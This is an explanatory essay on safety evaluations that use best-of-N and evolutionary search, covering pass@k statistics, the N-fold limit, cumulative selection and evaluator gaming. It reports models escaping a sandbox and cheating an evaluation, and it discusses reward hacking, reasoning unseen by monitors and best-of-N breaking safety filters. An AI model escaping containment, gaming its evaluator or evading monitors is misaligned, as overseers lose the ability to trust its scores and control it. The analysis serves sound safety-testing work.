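# Evaluating the Search Process as Well as the Model: Best-of-N Sampling, Evolutionary Pipelines and the Exploits They Find

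## What is being tested: a model, an attempt or a search

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Before releasing a new one, developers test whether it can do things that would make it dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. The simplest way to report the result is to give the share of tries that succeed. But people also run models inside larger programs, which make thousands of tries at one problem, score each one and build on the best. Some of these programs have reached results that the same model would almost never reach in one try. So a test score can describe the model, a single try or the whole search, and the three scores can be very different.

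Discussions of AI safety often refer to what a model can do "in a single forward pass". Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one forward pass, the network processes the text so far and produces one more token, so an answer of five hundred tokens takes roughly five hundred passes. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, use the phrase to separate reasoning inside the network from reasoning that the model writes out before it answers (its chain of thought), and they attribute most capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Even their tests without written reasoning involve more than one pass, since some of the questions call for long answers or several turns.

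The attempt is the more useful unit. An attempt is one complete try at a task by a model, from prompt to submitted answer, however many tokens it takes. It can be a one-word reply or a long session in which the model reads a codebase, edits files and runs tests until it submits something. For evaluation, the important distinction is between one attempt and a search over many.

### Why attempts differ

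At each pass, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A different draw early in an answer changes the input to every later pass, so two attempts at the same prompt can produce very different answers. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw less probable tokens. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which in theory makes all attempts identical, though Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still give varying answers at that setting.

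Results can vary more between attempts when the model is an agent, meaning that it acts over many steps using tools. An agent's later steps depend on the files or database entries it has already changed, so an early mistake can make later steps fail. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats each task as having a success rate, perhaps 90% on one task and 50% on another, and recommends several attempts at each.

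How to use that rate depends on whether every attempt has to succeed or only one. In Anthropic's example, an agent succeeds in 75% of attempts. The chance that it succeeds three times out of three is about 42%, which is the relevant figure for a business whose customers expect the agent to work every time. The chance that it succeeds at least once in three attempts is about 98%. Evaluators call the probability of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and it is the relevant figure for anyone who can discard failures without consequence, as many attackers can.

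In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N attempts from the same model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The model doesn't change, and no attempt benefits from any other. The whole gain comes from choosing among the attempts, so it depends on the evaluator, which is the program, test suite or judge that scores them. A pass@k figure doesn't reflect this dependence, because it counts a success even if no one could have identified it among the attempts. Best-of-N returns that success only if the evaluator ranks it first.

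### The harness

A model by itself answers one prompt and stops. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, explains in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) that a model has no memory between calls, and that when it asks to use a tool, other software has to run the tool and return the result. That software is called the harness, or scaffold, though usage of the two terms varies. Hugging Face would reserve "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and decides when to stop, but it acknowledges that many products use "harness" for everything that isn't the model. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) uses a still broader definition that includes the scoring pipeline.

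The harness is the code around a model that supplies tools, memory, prompts and rules for what to try next. It is useful to treat scoring as separate from the harness because so much depends on it. The search process is everything that turns single attempts into a final result: the sampling, the harness, the evaluator, the rule for selecting among attempts, and the budget.

Even without a search, a success rate from single attempts depends on both the harness and the model. Anthropic's guide notes that a test of an agent tests the two working together. *How good is your harness?* compared results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line, and found that picking the best harness improved results about as much as picking the best model.

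### One turn of an evolutionary search

Best-of-N stops once it has picked the best attempt, whereas an evolutionary program search builds on its best attempts. A model rewrites programs, an evaluator scores them, and the better ones go back to the model for the next round.

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, made the method famous. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how it was applied to the cap set problem, which is to mark as many points as possible on an n-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line. Every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and lines wrap around at the edges. The researchers wrote a short program that adds points one at a time in order of priority, skipping any point that would complete a line, and had the model rewrite only the function that assigns the priorities.

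One turn goes as follows. The software first chooses parents from a database of all the valid programs so far. The database consists of separate populations, called islands, so that one early success can't take over everything. The software picks an island at random and groups its programs into clusters with identical scores on every test input. It then picks cluster $i$, whose score is $s_i$, with probability

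$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ works like temperature in text sampling. A high $T$ gives all clusters nearly equal chances of being chosen, and lowering it favours the highest-scoring cluster until that one is almost always chosen. FunSearch lowers $T$ as an island fills up with programs and then resets it, so the search alternates between exploring many clusters and concentrating on the best ones. Within a cluster, it favours shorter programs.

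The model then writes a new program. Its prompt contains two parent programs, the worse labelled version 0 and the better version 1, followed by an empty header for version 2, which the model fills in. The evaluator runs the new program under time and memory limits and scores it, in this case by counting the points in the set it builds. Programs that crash, exceed the limits or produce an invalid set are discarded. The others are stored in the database with their scores, on the island their parents came from, and the cycle repeats. Every four hours, the software clears the weaker half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from one of the surviving islands.

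The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so the database holds whatever the search has learned. After about a million samples, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known set of its kind. Only four of 140 runs found a set that large, so anyone who had run the system once would very probably have concluded that it could not.

AlphaEvolve is the successor to FunSearch. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives the system's loop in six lines of pseudocode, which match the steps above. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files, where FunSearch rewrote one function, and its prompts include more information about earlier results. It also used stronger models, a mixture of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, and thousands of samples were enough with them. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.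 The previous record was 49, from repeatedly applying a method published in 1969.

Novikov and colleagues also tested whether the loop improved results. When they gave the model the same starting program every time, which is close to plain best-of-N, the results were clearly worse on both problems they tried, with the same computing budget. On the matrix problem, replacing the mixture of models with a single small one also made the results worse.

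The model's part in the search can be smaller or larger than these descriptions suggest. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that are themselves searches. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so a single call to the model can start an ordinary computer search through millions of candidates. Ishibashi and colleagues gave the model a larger part. Their system, Vesper, replaces the single call with a coding agent that reads files, runs the evaluator and repairs its own errors before submitting. One attempt in Vesper therefore includes much of what would take several turns of the loop in other systems.

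Running such a search no longer requires a large laboratory. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* documents the system as a product for customers. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, a free imitation of AlphaEvolve, to study how many ones fit into a grid of zeros and ones without forming a forbidden pattern. They ran at least 300 turns for each grid size, at about ten minutes per hundred turns and $15 to $30 per size, and settled three previously open values.

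### Budget, width and depth

A search budget limits the resources a search may use, measured in attempts, tokens, money or time. Budgets that are equal in one unit may be unequal in another. An agent in Vesper uses several times as many tokens per program as a single call does, so Ishibashi and colleagues compared the two systems at an equal limit of 40 million tokens. Comparing them at equal numbers of attempts would have made the agents look better.

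How a search divides its budget also matters. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, define width as the number of independent runs, of which the searcher keeps the best, and depth as the number of successive steps within each run. With $k$ runs of $t$ steps, the budget is $B = k \times t$. Best-of-N is a search of depth one. Forty runs of 200 steps and one run of 8,000 steps both make 8,000 proposals, but there is no reason to expect the same result from both.

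Oved and colleagues tested three evolutionary strategies with the same model, gpt-5-mini, giving each strategy 40 runs of 200 steps. On a task of planning cheap data transfers between cloud servers, the EvoX strategy ranked last when the strategies were compared on one run each and first when they were compared on 40. On another task, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 steps. These tasks are harmless optimization puzzles, but a safety test that reports its budget as a single number would also omit how the budget was split between runs and steps.

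### What the safety tests are for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable serious harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers a skill dangerous when it weakens an obstacle that a particular actor faces on a credible path to harm. Doing well on a task is not enough by itself. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial where 153 participants had to carry out the work, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference.

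A developer hopes for low scores here, because they support an argument for releasing the model without heavier safeguards. The argument is roughly that the evaluators chose a task that anyone causing the harm would have to be able to do, and the system failed it despite their serious effort to get it to succeed, which specialists call elicitation. The argument then assumes that people outside the company will do no better, so the release adds little risk. It depends mostly on this claim about outsiders, which holds only if they can't search much harder than the evaluators did. They will have months or years after the release to build a better harness, and CSIS itself warns that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's expertise.

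An oversight-evasion assessment tests whether a system could get past the people and software meant to watch it. Some monitoring tools read a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble, so Ward and colleagues, for example, measured how much a model can work out without writing anything down. The strongest model they tested, GPT-5.5, could answer, with 50% reliability, questions that take a person about three minutes. They judge that this might be enough for a single decision, such as whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not for planning a long deception. The reassurance again depends on a low number, which they call a lower bound because better elicitation could raise it.

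They also say that they measured what models could do unseen, not what models do. The first is capability, which is whether a system can do something at all. The second is propensity, which is how often it does the thing when nobody has told it to. A model can have one without the other. An obedient model may skillfully help a criminal, while a disobedient one may be too weak to hurt anybody. The two also need to be scored differently. Someone testing capability has good reason to keep the best of a thousand attempts, since a user could do the same. But the worst of a thousand attempts is not enough to measure propensity, because it doesn't show how often the behavior happens.

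### Two meanings of "exploit"

In computer security, an exploit is a working use of a security flaw in real software, called a "software exploit" here. Researchers on program search use the same word for a loophole in the scoring code. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes one of the simplest cases, in which programs get an undeserved high score by returning a value of an unexpected type. Georgiev and colleagues encountered a subtler kind, in which the evaluator should confirm that a function is positive everywhere but tests only certain points, so a function that dips below zero between them can pass.

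Researchers call this reward hacking, evaluation hacking or cheating. A more neutral term is evaluator gaming, which means gaining score through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task, whether or not the exploit was intentional. It can happen unintentionally in an evolutionary loop because a program that scores well by accident becomes a parent like any other.

Both kinds of exploit can occur in one event. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their isolated environment, broken into systems at Hugging Face, and taken information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The break-in was a software exploit, and using the stolen information to cheat was evaluator gaming. Usually only one of the two is present, and readers of the results need to know which,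 because writing a working software exploit shows the ability that a cybersecurity test looks for, while fooling the scoring script shows something else and produces a score that overstates that ability.

### One in a thousand, or most days

Suppose a company tests whether a new model can write a software exploit that takes control of a practice server, and the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. A second team at the company leaves the model unchanged but builds a pipeline that uses it to make 2,000 attempts a day against a copy of the server and keeps any that succeed. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is one in 1,000, the pipeline will find at least one working exploit on about six days in seven. This doesn't involve gaming the test, because an attempt counts only if it really takes control of the server.

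The pipeline consists of a loop, a copy of the server and a token budget, and contains no knowledge of how to break into anything. Without it, though, a person with access to the model would need a thousand attempts, on average, to get one that works, and would need a way to tell which one worked. The first team can truthfully write that the model fails 99.9% of the time, and the second that the system succeeds most days. Which of these results should the safety report include?

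## How much selection can add to a model

The pipeline in the last example turned a success rate of one in 1,000 into a success on most days, without changing the model. To see what selection can do by itself, we first assume a perfect evaluator, which recognizes every success and never passes a failure. Real evaluators have flaws, and a search tends to find them.

Let $p$ be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. An attempt then fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability of at least one success is whatever is left:

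$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.001$, the chance of at least one success is 0.1% for one attempt, about 9.5% for 100 and about 63% for 1,000. A batch of 1,000 attempts contains one success on average, but some batches contain two or three and others contain none. Being 95% sure of a success takes about 3,000 attempts. The average wait for the first success is $1/p$ attempts.

| Success rate of one attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
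|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

While $kp$ is well below one, pass@k is very close to $kp$, so doubling the attempts nearly doubles the chance of success. The gains shrink only once success is likely. A small test can also easily miss an ability. A team that makes 100 attempts at a task with $p = 0.001$ will see no successes about 90% of the time.

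### Estimating pass@k from a log of attempts

In practice nobody knows $p$. An evaluator has a log of $n$ attempts at a task, of which $c$ succeeded, and the obvious method is to put $c/n$ into the formula in place of $p$. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex, warn that this gives a biased answer. They use a different estimator:

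$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction's denominator is the number of ways to pick $k$ attempts from the $n$ in the log, and its numerator is the number of those picks that contain no success. The estimator therefore gives the share of picks that contain at least one success.

Suppose a log holds 200 attempts and one success, and the evaluator wants pass@100. Half of all possible sets of 100 attempts from the log include the success, so the estimate is 50%. The obvious method puts the observed success rate, $p = 0.005$, into $1-(1-p)^{100}$ and gets 39%. It underestimates pass@100 on average because the pass@k curve flattens as $p$ grows, so a log with too many successes raises the estimate by less than a log with too few, by the same amount, lowers it.

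The estimator needs at least $k$ attempts in the log. If the log contains no successes, it returns zero for every $k$, even though $p$ may be above zero. It can also make the log seem to hold more evidence than it does. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the estimates at different values of $k$ all come from the same count of successes. A smooth curve from pass@1 to pass@200 for one task may come from a single lucky attempt.

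The value of $p$ also depends on how the model is sampled. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. Higher temperatures make the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of them has to be right. An evaluator who records attempts at the best temperature for a single try will therefore tend to underestimate what a search could get from the same model.

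### Why the average over many tasks rises more slowly

Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 programming problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. A success rate of 28.8% on every problem would have let 100 attempts solve practically all of them, but the problems varied widely in difficulty. The model succeeded in about 90% of attempts to write a function that adds one to every number in a list, and in about 0.5% of attempts at a problem that involved undoing a simple scrambling of text.

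Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, followed such averages much further, up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, went from solving 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems to solving 7.1%, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On math word problems, the researchers also tried voting and learned scorers in place of a perfect evaluator, but these methods found few of the extra correct answers. The averages often followed an approximate power law, in which multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor divides the negative logarithm of the average success rate by another fixed factor. Once most tasks succeed, this negative logarithm is nearly the same as the average failure rate.

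This is odd, because the formula for a single task gives an exponential. Each further attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by the same number, $1-p$, so that chance should shrink much faster than under a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) looked at the individual tasks behind two sets of results, one on 128 math problems and the other on 159 harmful requests that researchers had repeatedly tried to get models to answer. Each task followed its own exponential, as the formula predicts, so the power law had to come from averaging across tasks.

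A simple case shows how. Imagine a large set of tasks whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failing all $k$ attempts is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

After 99 attempts per task, 1% of the tasks remain unsolved, and after 999 attempts 0.1% do. This average failure rate follows a power law, although the failure rate on any single task does not. After $k$ attempts at each task, a search has solved nearly all the tasks with success rates well above $1/k$, and the remaining failures come mostly from tasks with rates around $1/k$ or lower. How quickly the average improves depends on how many such tasks there are.

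Schaeffer and colleagues prove this in general. If the density of tasks with success rate $p$ behaves like $C p^{\,b-1}$ when $p$ is close to zero, then for large $k$

$$-\log(\text{average pass@}k) \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma(b)$, the gamma function, is just a constant for any given $b$. They also prove the converse, under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, the set must contain very hard tasks in this proportion. A smaller $b$ means more of them and slower progress. In the evenly spread case $b$ is 1, and halving the failures takes twice as many attempts. With $b = 0.3$ it would take about ten times as many.

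The explanation also accounts for why Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception. The average success of the attacks followed a power law for most of the models in the jailbreaking data, but rose faster than any power law for this one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every harmful request had succeeded against it within the sampling budget, so no group of extremely resistant requests slowed the average down.

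For a safety test, the curve for a whole set of tasks can therefore be a poor guide to any one of them. A task with a success rate of one in 10,000 adds almost nothing to the average over the first few hundred attempts, but the model will probably have solved it by 10,000 attempts. If that task is the one that matters for the risk in question, it would be a mistake to conclude from a nearly flat average that more attempts would achieve little.

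### Predicting a large budget from a small one

Ten thousand attempts at every task can be very expensive, especially when each attempt is a long session with tools. The common shortcut is to measure pass@k for small $k$, plot it on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues argue that this is bad statistics. The points aren't independent, since they come from the same attempts, and some are much noisier than others. The true curve may not be a power law, or it may become one only at values of $k$ larger than those measured. In their tests, the extended lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

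They model the tasks instead of the curve. They assume that the success rates in a set of tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They then choose the parameters that make the observed counts of successes and failures most likely. The prediction for any $k$ follows directly:

$$\text{average pass@}k = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\,\beta)}$$

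Here $B$ is the beta function. Setting both parameters to 1 spreads the success rates evenly and gives the $1/(k+1)$ above. In general, the predicted failures fall off as $k^{-\alpha}$ for large $k$, so the fit in effect estimates how many very hard tasks the set contains.

Kazdan and colleagues also allocate attempts differently. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far and, among those tied, to the one with the fewest attempts. This gives harder tasks more attempts. Distinguishing a 25% success rate from a 75% one barely helps to estimate pass@1,000, because 1,000 attempts would solve either task. Their predictions were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts at each of 100 to 200 tasks. This held for programming problems, math problems and harmful requests.

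The method has limits that matter for safety. With 10,000 real attempts per task, Kazdan and colleagues couldn't check success rates below about one in 10,000, and they note that large developers need predictions for budgets several orders of magnitude larger. The true success rates also may not fit a beta distribution. Most importantly, the method assumes that every attempt at a task has the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues say this excludes methods that learn from earlier attempts, such as repairing code after seeing it fail. Evolutionary search also learns from earlier attempts, so these predictions don't apply to it.

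### The N-fold limit

Best-of-N also cannot make any output more than $N$ times as likely as it is in a single attempt, whatever the evaluator prefers. Suppose a single attempt produces an output with probability $q$. Best-of-N can return that output only if at least one of the $N$ attempts produces it, which happens with probability $1-(1-q)^N$, and this is never more than $Nq$. The same limit holds for a group of outputs, such as all the working exploits for a given server.

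An output gets close to the full factor of $N$ only if it is rare and the evaluator ranks it at the top. If such an output has probability $q = 0.001$ on a single attempt, best-of-100 can make it 95 times as likely, and best-of-1,000 can make it 632 times as likely. More generally, when no single output is very likely, best-of-N multiplies an output's probability by about $N v^{N-1}$, where $v$ is the share of attempts that it outscores. With ten attempts, the top-ranked outputs become about ten times as likely, while an output in the middle of the ranking becomes about fifty times less likely.

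The usual measure of the total change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each output, take the logarithm of its probability under best-of-N divided by its probability in a single attempt, then average this over the outputs that best-of-N returns. No output becomes more than $N$ times as likely, so the divergence can't exceed $\log N$. Averaging $\log(N v^{N-1})$ gives a slightly lower figure, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved to be an upper bound:

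$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N = 1{,}000$, the bound is about 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 8.5 bits. For a million attempts, it is 12.8 nats. Each doubling of $N$ raises the bound by just under one bit, so the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the change a search can produce.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. In their example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the evaluator prefers 1. As $N$ grows, best-of-N soon returns 1 almost every time, so the divergence levels off at $\log 2$, about 0.7 nats, while the formula keeps growing. The divergence in the exploit example is also below the bound, at about 3.7 nats with $p = 0.001$ and 1,000 attempts. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so unlikely that the same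 one almost never turns up twice.

Beirami and colleagues suggest that the bound could help a risk team guarantee that a deployed system hasn't drifted too far from a safe model. It seems weak for this, because the divergence is an average and can stay small while one rare output becomes much more common. If selection raises the probability of a dangerous output from one in a million to one in 1,000, that output adds only about 0.007 nats to the divergence. Beirami and colleagues also note that best-of-N with a hostile scoring rule can break a model's safeguards. The N-fold limit is more useful to a safety tester because it applies directly to the dangerous output. If a model produces something once in a trillion attempts, the chance of finding it in a million attempts is at most one in a million.

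Best-of-N depends on what the model already produces at some reasonable rate. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coverage Principle* that putting enough probability on good answers is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. The standard measures of a model's quality don't reveal whether a model meets this condition. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the model's overall fit to its training data kept improving while the probability it gave to some good answers fell.

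Further training can have a similar effect. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which the original model needs at most six attempts on average to find the best answer. A basic form of reinforcement learning then raises the average reward but makes that answer exponentially rare for a long stretch of training. A search can therefore find less with a model that has better average scores, and a tester can't assume that the version with the higher pass@1 also has the higher pass@1,000.

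### Monkeys at typewriters

The title of *Large Language Monkeys* refers to the theorem that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random forever will almost surely type the works of Shakespeare. The theorem is true, but it needs far more attempts than anyone will ever be able to make. The monkey is a useful test of the N-fold limit because it is about as bad as a model can be. With 27 keys, for the letters and the space, it types the 18 characters of "to be or not to be" in one attempt with probability $27^{-18}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{-26}$. A perfect evaluator choosing among a trillion attempts can multiply this by at most a trillion, which leaves a chance of about $1.7 \times 10^{-14}$.

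Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a typical language model gives every allowed sequence of tokens some positive probability, yet many sequences are too unlikely to appear in any practical number of samples. Nearly every model *could* therefore write a working exploit, so it is more informative to ask how many attempts it would need.

Brown and colleagues tried eight models from an older family called Pythia on the programming problems where Gemma-2B reached 7.1%. With the same 10,000 attempts per problem and the same tests to check the answers, none of the eight solved a single problem. The search was identical, so the difference must come from the models. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained less code.

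If a model fails all 10,000 attempts at a problem, one can be fairly confident that its success rate is below about three in 10,000, but the failures don't show how far below. The rate could be one in 100,000, in which case a determined user with a larger budget could find a solution, or it could be as low as that of a monkey typing at random.

### Searches that keep their progress

Everything so far assumes that each attempt starts from scratch. Suppose a task has three steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.01. A single attempt succeeds with probability $0.01^3$, or one in a million, so blind sampling needs about a million attempts on average. But if the evaluator can score each step, the search can keep a correct first step and work only on the second, then do the same for the third. Each step then takes about 100 attempts on average, so the whole task takes about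 300. These attempts also use less compute, since each covers only one step.

More generally, if step $i$ succeeds with probability $q_i$, the average numbers of attempts are

$$\text{blind sampling: } \frac{1}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_s} \qquad\qquad \text{cumulative selection: } \frac{1}{q_1}+\frac{1}{q_2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{q_s}$$

Cumulative selection keeps each correct step, so the difficulties of the steps add up instead of multiplying as they do in blind sampling. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, for a model that writes random zeros and ones when the only acceptable output is a string of $D$ zeros. The expected number of calls to the model is $2^D D$ if a checker sees only finished strings, but $2D$ if it can reject each wrong digit as it appears. For a string of 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls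 compared with 40.

The N-fold limit applies to each round of selection separately, so cumulative selection doesn't violate it. In the earlier three-step task, 100 attempts at each step can make the right step up to 100 times as likely, so three rounds can make the whole solution up to a million times as likely with only 300 attempts. The actual chance of getting through all three steps is about 25%, compared with 0.03% if the search spent the same 300 attempts on the whole task at once. Beirami and colleagues show that the bound on divergence also grows with repeated selection. When a program generates an answer in blocks and selects the best of $N$ candidates for each, the bound increases in proportion to the number of blocks.

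The savings assume that the evaluator can score the steps separately and that the search keeps its progress. Suppose a thief is trying to open a combination lock with three dials of 100 numbers each. If each dial clicks at the right number, the thief needs at most 300 tries, but if the lock gives no sign until all three are right, it could take a million, and keeping notes doesn't help much. Botta and colleagues prove that some writing tasks are like the silent lock. They hide a secret string in the model's behavior so that a wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong. Without a step-by-step checker, any method then needs exponentially many calls.

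Scoring steps is also harder than scoring finished work. The checker in this proof has to determine whether a partial answer can still be completed, and a first step can look fine even when the answer can't be completed from there. Checkers that learn to do this from data make mistakes. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) warn in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that even small errors can build up over the course of an answer until the method fails. They propose letting the search undo earlier steps.

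Evolutionary program search usually has no list of steps to check, but a graded score can serve much the same purpose by rewarding partial progress. In FunSearch, for example, a program that found slightly larger sets was more likely to become a parent. This may partly explain why AlphaEvolve did worse when Novikov and colleagues made it start from the same program every time. In a test of software exploits, the search gets no feedback on partial progress if the practice server reports only whether an attempt took control. If the evaluator also gives credit for crashing the server, and then for controlling what happens after the crash, the search can build on partial success.

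The main danger in using pass@k to argue that a model is safe is that it can overstate how many attempts an attacker needs. A tester may correctly estimate that a model completes an attack once in a million independent attempts and conclude that an attacker would need about a million. But an attacker who can check each stage and continue from the successful ones may need far fewer. To rule that out, the tester would have to know how often the model completes each stage after completing the earlier ones, which an overall success rate doesn't show.

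Cumulative selection still needs a model with a reasonable chance of completing every step. If two steps each succeed once in ten attempts and a third succeeds once in a billion, the search needs about a billion attempts, however well it scores the first two. The monkey typing at random has no step that hard, since each character has a one in 27 chance of being right. With a checker that confirms each correct character as it comes, the monkey would type "to be or not to be" in about 486 keystrokes on average. That checker must already contain the whole line, whereas a program that counts the points in a set can identify a record without containing a method for building one.

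## How search finds flaws in its own evaluator

Real evaluators make mistakes, unlike the checker that confirmed the monkey's keystrokes. A test suite misses some inputs, and a model that grades essays may give too much credit for length. Selection uses only the score, so an attempt that scores well by mistake is kept just like one that deserves its score. Whether a bigger search makes this worse depends on how the evaluator scores.

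### Pass/fail scores and graded scores

Suppose a single attempt at a programming task has probability $p = 0.2$ of being a true solution and probability $e = 0.001$ of being a loophole, meaning an attempt that games the evaluator. All other attempts fail. True solutions are then 200 times as common as loopholes.

A pass/fail evaluator passes both kinds, and the search returns one of the passing attempts at random. The chance that this winner is a loophole is

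$$\frac{e}{p+e}$$

or about 0.5%. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. Drawing more of them makes it more likely that something passes, but it doesn't change the mix of true solutions and loopholes among those that do.

A graded evaluator gives a number, such as the speed of a program, and best-of-N returns the attempt with the highest. If the loophole scores higher than any true solution, best-of-N returns it whenever it turns up at least once, which happens with probability

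$$1-(1-e)^N$$

This is the pass@k formula with $e$ in place of $p$. For $N = 1{,}000$ it gives about 63%. A batch of that size contains about 200 true solutions and, on average, one loophole, but a single loophole is enough to beat them all. The 63% does not depend on how good the model is at the real task, because the formula no longer contains $p$.

| Attempts | Pass/fail evaluator: share of winners that are loopholes | Graded evaluator: chance of returning a loophole |
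|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 99.3% |

The pass/fail result is less reassuring for hard tasks. If $p$ is also 0.001, half the winners exploit loopholes, and on a task that the model can't do at all, every winner does. So the budget matters when a test mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, half with $p = 0.2$ and half impossible for the model, with $e = 0.001$ on all of them. One attempt at each gives about ten passes, of which 1% are false. A thousand attempts at each give about 82 passes, of which 39% are false, because once the search has solved the easy half, every new pass comes from a loophole in the impossible half.

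Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024) that resampling until an answer passes can't lower the share of passing answers that are wrong, so accuracy levels off below 100% however large the budget. On two sets of coding problems, weaker models had a higher share of wrong answers among those that passed, as the formula predicts when $p$ falls and $e$ doesn't. A weak model with unlimited attempts may therefore never match one attempt by a strong model.

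Later work has looked at systems that use both kinds of evaluator. A filter first rejects responses that seem unsafe, and a second model ranks the rest by quality. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that such a system can return an unsafe response almost every time when $N$ is large enough, even if the average errors of the filter and the ranking are both arbitrarily close to zero. The paper's simplest example gives exactly the formula for graded scores. An evaluator's accuracy on ordinary attempts is therefore a poor guide to its performance in a search, which depends on the few attempts ranked highest.

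Search can find a loophole even when the responses that exploit it score lower on average. In one simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of attempts were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. Among those that passed, the unsafe attempts had much lower average scores than the safe ones, but their scores varied five times as much. The share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from about 2% with one attempt to 99.96% with 8,192, because the highest score in a large batch nearly always came from the more variable group. Choosing at random among the responses that passed kept the share near 2%, as the pass/fail formula predicts.

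With real models the effect was smaller, and its direction depended on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses from a small open model to each of 714 harmful requests, filtered them with one safety classifier, and used another to judge which of the responses that passed were really unsafe. When they ranked those responses with a reward model called Beaver, the share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one attempt to 13.4% with 256. When they ranked the same responses with a different reward model, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%. The difference came from how highly each reward model scored the unsafe responses that the filter had missed. The second classifier also makes mistakes, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the comparison.

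### When the score keeps rising and the quality doesn't

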